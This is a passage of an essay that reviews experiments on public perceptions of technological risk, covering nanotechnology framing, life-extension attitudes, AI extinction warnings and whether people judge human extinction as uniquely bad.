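| Nanorobots get out of control and threaten humanity | 0.694 | 0.042 |
| Nanosystems enter living organisms and lead to humanity's demise | 0.927 | 0.095 |
| Nanotechnology produces hybrids of human and machine | 0.994 | 0.021 |
| Nanotechnology causes harms that are still unknown | 0.065 | 0.002 |

The type of benefit made no reliable difference. This doesn't contradict the affect heuristic, because every participant read about some benefit, and cancer drugs and tennis rackets may have reassured people equally well.

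The type of company mattered more. People who read about multinationals gave higher probabilities for five of the six scenarios, and three of those differences were between 10 and almost 30 percentage points. Schütz and Wiedemann suggest that people who know nothing about a technology judge it by something familiar, such as how they feel about big business. In Cobb's survey, about 60% of Americans had little trust in the industry's leaders to protect the public.

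Schütz and Wiedemann call the company's characteristics factually irrelevant to the risk, which goes a little too far. A company powerful enough to resist regulators might well do more damage, and participants had just read that these companies would become more powerful.

The evidence is weakest for the catastrophic scenarios. Running six tests raises the chance of a false positive, so a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, to about 0.008. Only the results for environmental damage and unknown harms meet this stricter threshold. Participants considered the three science-fiction scenarios, including runaway nanorobots, the least likely, and there is no firm evidence that a dislike of multinationals changed that.

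### Healing the sick and improving the healthy

Cobb later studied a question closer to transhumanism with Clark Miller and Sean Hays of Arizona State University: whether people object to altering the body or only to altering it for the wrong purpose. NC State's *Survey* describes their national experiment, in which 849 people considered medical and physical uses of nanotechnology, from advanced cancer treatments to bionic limbs that would make people stronger.

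One group saw no picture and read no framing statement. A second saw an unrealistic illustration of a tiny medical device. Two more groups saw the picture with a framing statement. One of them read that the technology could restore an ill person to full health, and the other read that it could make people faster, stronger and smarter. The last two groups saw the same picture and statements, along with information about possible health risks.

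The therapeutic description produced much greater support and made people see more benefits. NC State reports the direction of the effects but not their size. With about 140 people in each group, support would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage points between two groups for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

People who read about the treatment as a therapy were also more willing to have insurers pay for it, and more worried that patients without insurance could not afford it. People who see a treatment as medicine may mind more when only the rich can have it. Most Americans in Pew's 2013 survey already expected unequal access to life extension, and describing it as therapy might make them angrier about that inequality.

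This may not have been a framing effect, because curing an illness and making a healthy soldier faster are different uses, and it is reasonable to support one and not the other. Bostrom and other transhumanists, who see no deep moral difference between healing and enhancement, would say that the public had reacted to a label. A drug that slowed ageing would make a better test, because researchers could truthfully describe the same pill as healing or as enhancement.

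Information about health risks raised support for nanotechnology among people who had already heard of it and slightly lowered support among those who had not. The picture had no significant overall effect, but it made people who were new to the subject less supportive. Cobb concluded that companies and scientists need not be afraid to mention risks. However, most people in the audience for an unfamiliar technology are new to it, so mentioning risks may slightly lower their support.

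### The familiarity hypothesis

Many researchers expected people to like nanotechnology more as they learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009), the best-known test of this idea, calls it the familiarity hypothesis. Support for it came from polls like the one in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, where 59% of people who were aware of nanotechnology supported it, compared with 28% of those who were not.

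But Dan Kahan, who led the test, thought the pollsters had confused cause and effect. He pointed out in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to read about new inventions before everyone else does, so learning about nanotechnology need not have caused their approval.

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes the full experiment. In December 2006, about 1,850 Americans answered an online survey. Roughly 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The risks were that people might breathe in harmful nanomaterials, that the materials might damage the environment, and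 that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. The text didn't mention self-replicating machines, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people judge the danger of grey goo.

Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale. Kahan's team compared separate groups because people who are questioned both before and after reading something may change their answers just to seem open-minded.

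Among those who read only the definition, people who knew more about nanotechnology again viewed it more favourably. Of those who had heard some or a lot about it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the better-informed people were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Knowledge of nanotechnology is unlikely to reduce worry about these unrelated issues, so something else about these people probably explains both their knowledge and their lower levels of worry.

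### Balanced information and divided opinion

The theory of cultural cognition holds that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is safe and that behaviour they dislike is dangerous. Kahan and his colleagues used 30 questions to measure people's values on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves with little interference, to communitarians, who put more weight on the common good. The other runs from hierarchs, who are comfortable with differences of rank and authority, to egalitarians, who want to reduce them.

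The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will play down the dangers of a technology, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business and reflect badly on those in charge. Egalitarian communitarians already blame industry for inequality and selfishness, so they should readily believe that a technology is dangerous. In the table, 1 means that the risks greatly outweigh the benefits, and 4 means that the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

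| Group | Definition only | Balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Had heard little or nothing before | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| Had heard some or a lot before | 3.23 | 3.11 | −0.12 |

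The average response among people who had heard little or nothing did not change, though it should have become more positive if familiarity brought support. Two short paragraphs convey little knowledge, and a supporter of the hypothesis could say that real familiarity takes years. But participants in the 2008 citizens' forum on human enhancement studied the subject at much greater length and became less confident that the benefits outweighed the risks.

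The average did not change, but opinions moved in opposite directions. Given only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, by 0.08 points. After both groups read the same balanced text, egalitarian communitarians were less favourable by 0.24 points. Kahan's team considered this strong support for cultural cognition.

The result is decent support, but the effect is not large. The gap shifted by 0.32 on a scale three points wide, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Individualism also seems to account for most of the effect. Hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians moved towards risk by the same amount, and the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians as a whole was only marginally significant.

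The gap between white and Black respondents grew from 0.35 to 0.74, a larger increase than between any of the value groups. Kahan's team points out that race is correlated with cultural values, so this fits the theory. The increase might also reflect different experiences of industry and government. A group of 350 would also have included few Black respondents.

Their explanation for the misleading polls is less convincing. They suggest that individualism makes people both more likely to learn about nanotechnology and more likely to approve of it. But their own model gives an otherwise average white communitarian about a 15% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, and a white individualist about 18%. Among people who read only the definition, individualists were slightly less favourable than communitarians. Being male fits the pattern much better, since men were both more familiar with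 nanotechnology and more positive about it. Kahan is probably right that the polls misled people about cause and effect, even if individualism isn't the main reason.

### Experts, sunscreen and arsenic

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments in the same series. In one, participants read arguments for and against nanotechnology from fictional policy experts. They tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever that expert's position. When both sides included experts who seemed to share their values, participants with different values moved closer together in their opinions.

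The other experiment gave everyone the same balanced account of the risks and benefits but emphasized different uses of nanotechnology. Emphasizing consumer goods made individualists see more benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risks. Emphasizing pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Because the information was the same, this is closer to a true framing effect than the results of most of the nanotechnology experiments.

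The researchers hoped to find a description that everyone would like. They presented nanotechnology as a way for companies to make money by cleaning up the environment, which should have pleased both sides, but people stayed divided. Descriptions of how nanotechnology could protect people from arsenic in groundwater or from biological weapons made it seem more dangerous. Kahan and Rejeski think that anxiety about arsenic carried over to the technology that was supposed to remove it.

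This is a problem for the simple version of the affect heuristic, in which news of a benefit makes a technology seem safer. Here the benefit was presented with something frightening, which seems to have had more influence. Drexler's proposed swarm of protective nanomachines might have the same effect on readers, since it is hard to explain the defence without first describing the attack.

### The split that was predicted

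Kahan and Rejeski warned in 2009 that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, but added that this was not inevitable.

Nanotechnology doesn't seem to have become a source of public conflict like nuclear power. American parties do not fight elections over nanoparticles as they do over climate policy, and pollsters who ask about threats to humanity now tend to leave nanotechnology off the list. Hidden differences may remain, and a new national survey that repeated the value scales could look for them, but a disagreement that appears only when researchers ask about it would not be a conflict of that kind.

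The experiment on expert credibility suggests one reason why Americans have not divided over nanotechnology. People divide when they see experts with recognisable values take opposite sides, and most Americans never saw experts do this over nanotechnology. If they came across the word at all, it was on a product such as sunscreen. There was also no famous accident that would have led them to form a view.

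Cultural cognition theory predicts who will take which side once a subject becomes controversial, but not which subjects will become controversial, which was harder to predict for nanotechnology. The lack of controversy over nanotechnology therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does show how little the theory can forecast.

The experiments' design also makes them a poor guide to people's long-term views. Participants typically heard or read a few sentences about something most of them barely knew, then gave an answer within minutes. Kahan's questionnaire took about ten minutes in total. Outside an experiment, people hear competing claims for years and can ignore the subject if they choose.

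Druckman and Bolsen are among the few researchers who followed up with their participants. People who had formed a clear opinion of carbon nanotubes judged new facts by whether they supported that opinion. An early description might therefore have a lasting influence by shaping how people interpret later information. This could only happen to people who had formed an opinion, and many may never have formed one about nanotechnology.

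Cobb and Kahan both relied on a single question about whether risks outweigh benefits, which also leaves some doubt about what the answers measured. Faunalytics' *Study Highlights Flaw In Common Approach Of Public Opinion Surveys About Science* summarises research from North Carolina State University that compared this question with more detailed ones. People who said that the risks of nanotechnology or biofuels outweighed the benefits then reported more benefits than risks when researchers asked about each separately. A frame could therefore change someone's overall judgement without changing their beliefs about particular harms.

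### Long life with and without good health

Pew's interviewers left people to imagine how healthy they would be at 120. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested how much expected health affects people's desire for a longer life. They asked 1,000 people online whether they would like to live to 85, 120 or 150, or indefinitely. Each person answered three times, imagining first that both mind and body stayed young, then only the mind, and then only the body.

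With full health, 797 of the 1,000 people chose to live to at least 120. About 42% of the whole sample wanted to live indefinitely, and only 20% chose 85. With partial health, where only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65.3% chose 85. Of those, 70.1% switched to 120 or more when offered full health. This switch was more common among people with some interest in science (445 of 622) than among those with none (13 of 31).

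Donner and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to live longer because they wrongly equate a long life with a long period of frailty. Their main survey doesn't quite show this. Its less healthy scenarios specified that either the mind or the body would age, so it measured what people think of decline rather than what they assume when health isn't mentioned. Respondents unsurprisingly preferred lasting youth to a young body with an ageing mind.

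In their second, more informative survey, the researchers asked 1,500 people through Google's survey service, and 74.4% wanted to live to 120 or longer if good health was guaranteed, compared with 57.4% if it was not. The guarantee removed about 40% of the refusals (17 of 42.6 percentage points), a substantial effect but much smaller than the one in the main survey. It is unclear why a majority chose 120 or longer without any promise of health, when most of Pew's respondents said they would turn down treatments that would let them live that long.

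Part of the explanation may be that Pew asked about accepting medical treatments, and many people who would enjoy the extra years may distrust the drugs. The range of answers probably matters too. Donner's main survey offered no ages between 85 and 120, so a person who hoped to reach 100 had to choose an age at least 15 years off. Rosenthal's team offered different ranges in Singapore, which may help explain why so few people there wanted to live past 120 even if promised good health.

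Donner's result isn't strictly a framing effect, because healthy extra years and frail ones are different outcomes, and people can consistently want one but not the other. Whether describing the extra years as healthy corrects a mistake depends on what future treatments will do. If they slow ageing as a whole, people who picture decades of frailty are wrong. If they only keep sick people alive for longer, as Fukuyama feared, that picture is right and the promise of perfect health is misleading.

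As evidence for the hopeful view, Donner's team cites research on people who live past 110. They had age-related diseases for about 5% of their lives, compared with about 18% for a control group, which shows that a very long life can be mostly healthy. But people who reach 110 without life-extension drugs are extremely unusual, and the drugs may not keep other people as healthy.

The participants were also choosing lifespans for themselves, and nobody asked them how dangerous longer lives would be for others. Donner's team noted that Pew had found more people calling the treatments bad for society than good, and suggested testing whether a promise of youthful health would reverse that too. It might, if people mainly fear having to support millions of frail 110-year-olds. But good health would not relieve crowding, and it would let an ageless dictator like the one Caplan describes stay in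 power longer.

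## Experiments on AI warnings and judgements of extinction

Most of the experiments on nanotechnology and life extension left out the worst cases. Several experiments on AI focus on them, partly because critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Part of this criticism is psychological, and implies that people who have just read about the end of humanity will care less about biased algorithms and lost jobs.

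### Headlines about the end of humanity

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, another 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

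Participants in the third study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the first study, participants had rated only capability, and Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that their answers mixed up likelihood and impact.

The warning headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how they changed ratings of *present* harms. The p-values allow for the large number of tests the researchers ran.

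| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
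| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the warnings distracted people, these changes should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The one fall is plausible, because someone who has just imagined extinction might find a biased hiring program less important. But the third study found no such fall, and its estimate is precise enough to make a fall of 0.42 unlikely.

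In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. Scope neglect could explain this. The rating scale could too, since someone who rates the impact of job losses as 9 can rate extinction only slightly higher.

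When Hoes announced the results, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected strongly to that phrase but accepted the finding, reasoning that any bias she had would have pushed her towards the opposite result.

### Concern is not the same as attention

Participants in these experiments could rate every harm as serious, but newspaper space, legislative time and research budgets are limited. A story about extinction takes space from another story even if every reader stays just as worried about bias. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise, regulators' attention and how institutions set their agendas.

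In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. To test whether warnings draw institutions' attention away from present problems, somebody would have to count hearings, grants or articles on each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning. Even those counts would be hard to interpret, since the best-known warnings came soon after ChatGPT, which drew attention to every kind of harm at once.

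### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners want to know which warnings get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score, which they could do in the Zurich experiments.

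Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages people thought would move them to act, not which ones they believed. A man who thinks extinction is quite likely might still choose the message about jobs, because he can imagine what he would ask his representative to do about jobs. The scores are also relative, so if he would sign a petition on any of the six themes but would sign the one on extinction last, his answers would put extinction at the bottom. The test therefore cannot show that warnings about extinction put people off.

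Also, no one had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with jobs being the best theme for political action, and it suggests that people's survey choices may be a poor guide to what they will do.

Trippenbach and two of his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, and the fourth author works for the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction from AI seriously and want laws that would reduce the risk. They plan to win support by talking about jobs and children, then use that support to secure safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They had no obvious wish to see the extinction messages fail, but they had already argued for more concrete messages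 on other grounds, and they presented the test as confirmation. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower the result for a whole theme, as a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did for mental health.

The researchers offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Their own results count against the first, because warnings about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but worked better. The third fits the results more easily, since most people have a job or know a child.

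### Nuclear war, fiction and the order of a story

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy although no full nuclear war had ever happened. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but if the film had failed, they could have used the same memories to explain why, by saying that real bombing made fiction look trivial.

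They argue that the films *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help audiences picture a machine takeover but also make it look like entertainment. They did not examine this in their message test.

If concreteness matters, a real incident should help a warning about catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious played warnings about AI to small groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all of them. The story begins with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describes the attack on Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes. The firm did not randomly assign people to hear the parts in different orders, so the tests can't show whether the order mattered. They do suggest that a warning about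 catastrophe can work when it follows more familiar concerns.

### Changing the words or changing the content

Critics often blame alarm about AI on language that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited articles about chatbots and articles about recommendation systems into two versions with the same content, and gave Americans seven or eight pages on one of the two topics. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

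Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses.

The choice of words made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured the conclusion that the versions had similar effects, and the other was inconclusive. The study is closer to a pure framing experiment than most work on nanotechnology, but it shows only the immediate effect of one reading, whereas people encounter such language for years.

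A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks and other major harms, including a passage comparing AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. For the first of these, the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. The result was inconclusive for losing control of AI, the question closest to the fear of extinction. The excerpts seem to have worsened people's opinion of AI in general without clearly convincing them of the text's central claim.

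Part of the fall in confidence about testing may come from the questions themselves, because the researchers asked different ones before and after the reading and did not vary which came first. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same way both times. The comparison with nuclear weapons was only one passage among many, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect of its own. The experiment also did not vary the use of a word like "superintelligence".

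### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought about the risk before and after the event.

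Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer. The change depended heavily on how much respondents had already heard.

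| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The audience also answered a question about priority, using the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Rethink Priorities had found 59% agreement among American adults in 2023. Because nearly all of the Harvard audience agreed at the start, the rise in strong agreement is more informative than the rise in overall agreement.

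People who attend a talk on human extinction are not typical of the public, or even of Harvard, where about 40% of undergraduates had agreed with the statement in 2024. Only 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience answered both surveys, and another 40 answered only the first. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results exaggerate the change.

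There was no control group either. Without a similar audience that heard a different talk or none, the organisers could not separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the subject. Answering the same questions again straight after a speaker has made his case may also push people towards his view, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was a co-author of the report, which lists most of these problems.

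The effect may not last long. Before the talk, estimates had no significant relationship with familiarity. Since newcomers' estimates rose the most, people who had heard the arguments before might be expected to arrive with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who keep reading come across good replies. Or perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were already unusually worried. A later survey would help to distinguish these explanations, but Kestin and Soares did not report one.

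### Changing beliefs without changing priorities

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found a weak connection between seeing extinction as more likely and wanting more done about it, although estimates and priorities rose together at Harvard. They studied extinction in general, with AI as one of several possible causes.

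In a 2022 American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when other Americans ranked eight problems in 2024, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% in both surveys. In 2022, the median respondent said the chance would have to reach 30% for extinction to be the top priority.

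Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everybody in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The comparison should have made the second risk look much worse, and their median threshold for it was indeed lower, at 9.5% compared with 20% in the control group. But when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as health care and education, they gave extinction no more priority than the control group did. On a scale from −3 to +3, the averages were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance.

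In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but dangerous enough to justify preparing for. The researchers hoped that people would see why a small chance of extinction matters. The median estimate of that chance was 5% among people who had the training and 12% among those who had not, but their thresholds and priorities were no different. The examples may have taught people what a small probability looks like, as the lightning example may have for the graduates surveyed alongside the forecasting tournament.

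The control groups give some reason to doubt Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. In the first experiment, the control group leaned on average towards preventing extinction (+0.54). In the second, two months later, the control group leaned towards the everyday problems (−0.68). Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website. The gap of 1.2 points is many times larger than the effect of either lesson, so something about the samples or the earlier questions seems to matter a good deal. It is safer to conclude only that these two lessons did not change people's priorities.

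### Extinction and near-extinction

How much priority preventing extinction deserves depends partly on whether extinction is much worse than a disaster that some people survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and everyone dying was greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because extinction destroys the whole human future, but he expected most people to disagree.

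Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make it more believable that humanity could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

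With a world population of eight billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion, so the first is worse by number of deaths. Someone who calls the second step worse must be counting something besides the immediate deaths. Schubert and colleagues describe such people as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They also gave randomly chosen groups other versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras. Another made people sterile instead of killing them, so that humanity could end without mass killing. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. In the last version, survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes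 in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
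| Promise of a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction, at least when nobody prompts them. The zebra result suggests that one reason is their focus on individual human victims. People may think less about individual victims when the victims are animals, which leaves more attention for the loss of the species. The British sterility result also supports this explanation, but the American difference was too small to be reliable.

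The reminder comes closest to a framing effect. It mostly restated what the outcomes already implied, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Participants may also have inferred which answer the researchers wanted, since they read an instruction in bold type to consider the long-term consequences. The percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, but including them makes little difference. The share of all British participants still rises from 19% without a prompt to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the promise of a good future.

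In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concluded that such judgements may be relatively unstable, partly because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. That makes it risky to cite either the 23% or the 77% as what the public really believes.

The distinction between catastrophe and extinction affects which danger people should want governments to deal with first. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe and AI more likely to cause extinction. Someone who agrees with them could still put nuclear war first if they think losing the last survivors is only a little worse than losing most people.

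### What people expect to lose

Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the size of the loss depends on how good the future would have been. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, rating it 4.5 on average on a scale where 4 meant "about as good". Participants who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

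Transhumanists expect a future far better than the present, so they may already have that promise in mind when they answer Parfit's question, while most other people answer the version with no prompt. This would help explain why the early writers paid so much attention to extinction despite their enthusiasm for the technologies that might cause it. The people focused on existential risk fit this account, since most of them found extinction uniquely bad even without the promise of a very good future. But only 65 of them answered the final question, and the researchers recruited them partly through a newsletter for effective altruists. They may also simply believe that future lives count as much as present ones, however good those lives turn out to be.

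The results are also relevant to Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a small group built its own vision of the future into the definition of existential risk. Most people don't share that group's judgement about extinction unprompted, which supports the complaint. But most do once they assume the future will be wonderful, so the disagreement seems to be more about what to expect than what to value.

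However, the future that won people over was a world without war, crime or depression, which almost nobody would object to. It was not distinctively transhumanist, since the description didn't mention enhanced minds or the much longer lives that most of Pew's respondents said they did not want. Fukuyama would probably regard a posthuman future as one way of losing humanity.

The good future in the experiment also arrived without any risk, as long as no catastrophe killed everybody. Transhumanists usually expect such a future to come from the same technologies that create the danger. Describing that future to people might make extinction seem worse, but might also make them keener to build advanced AI.
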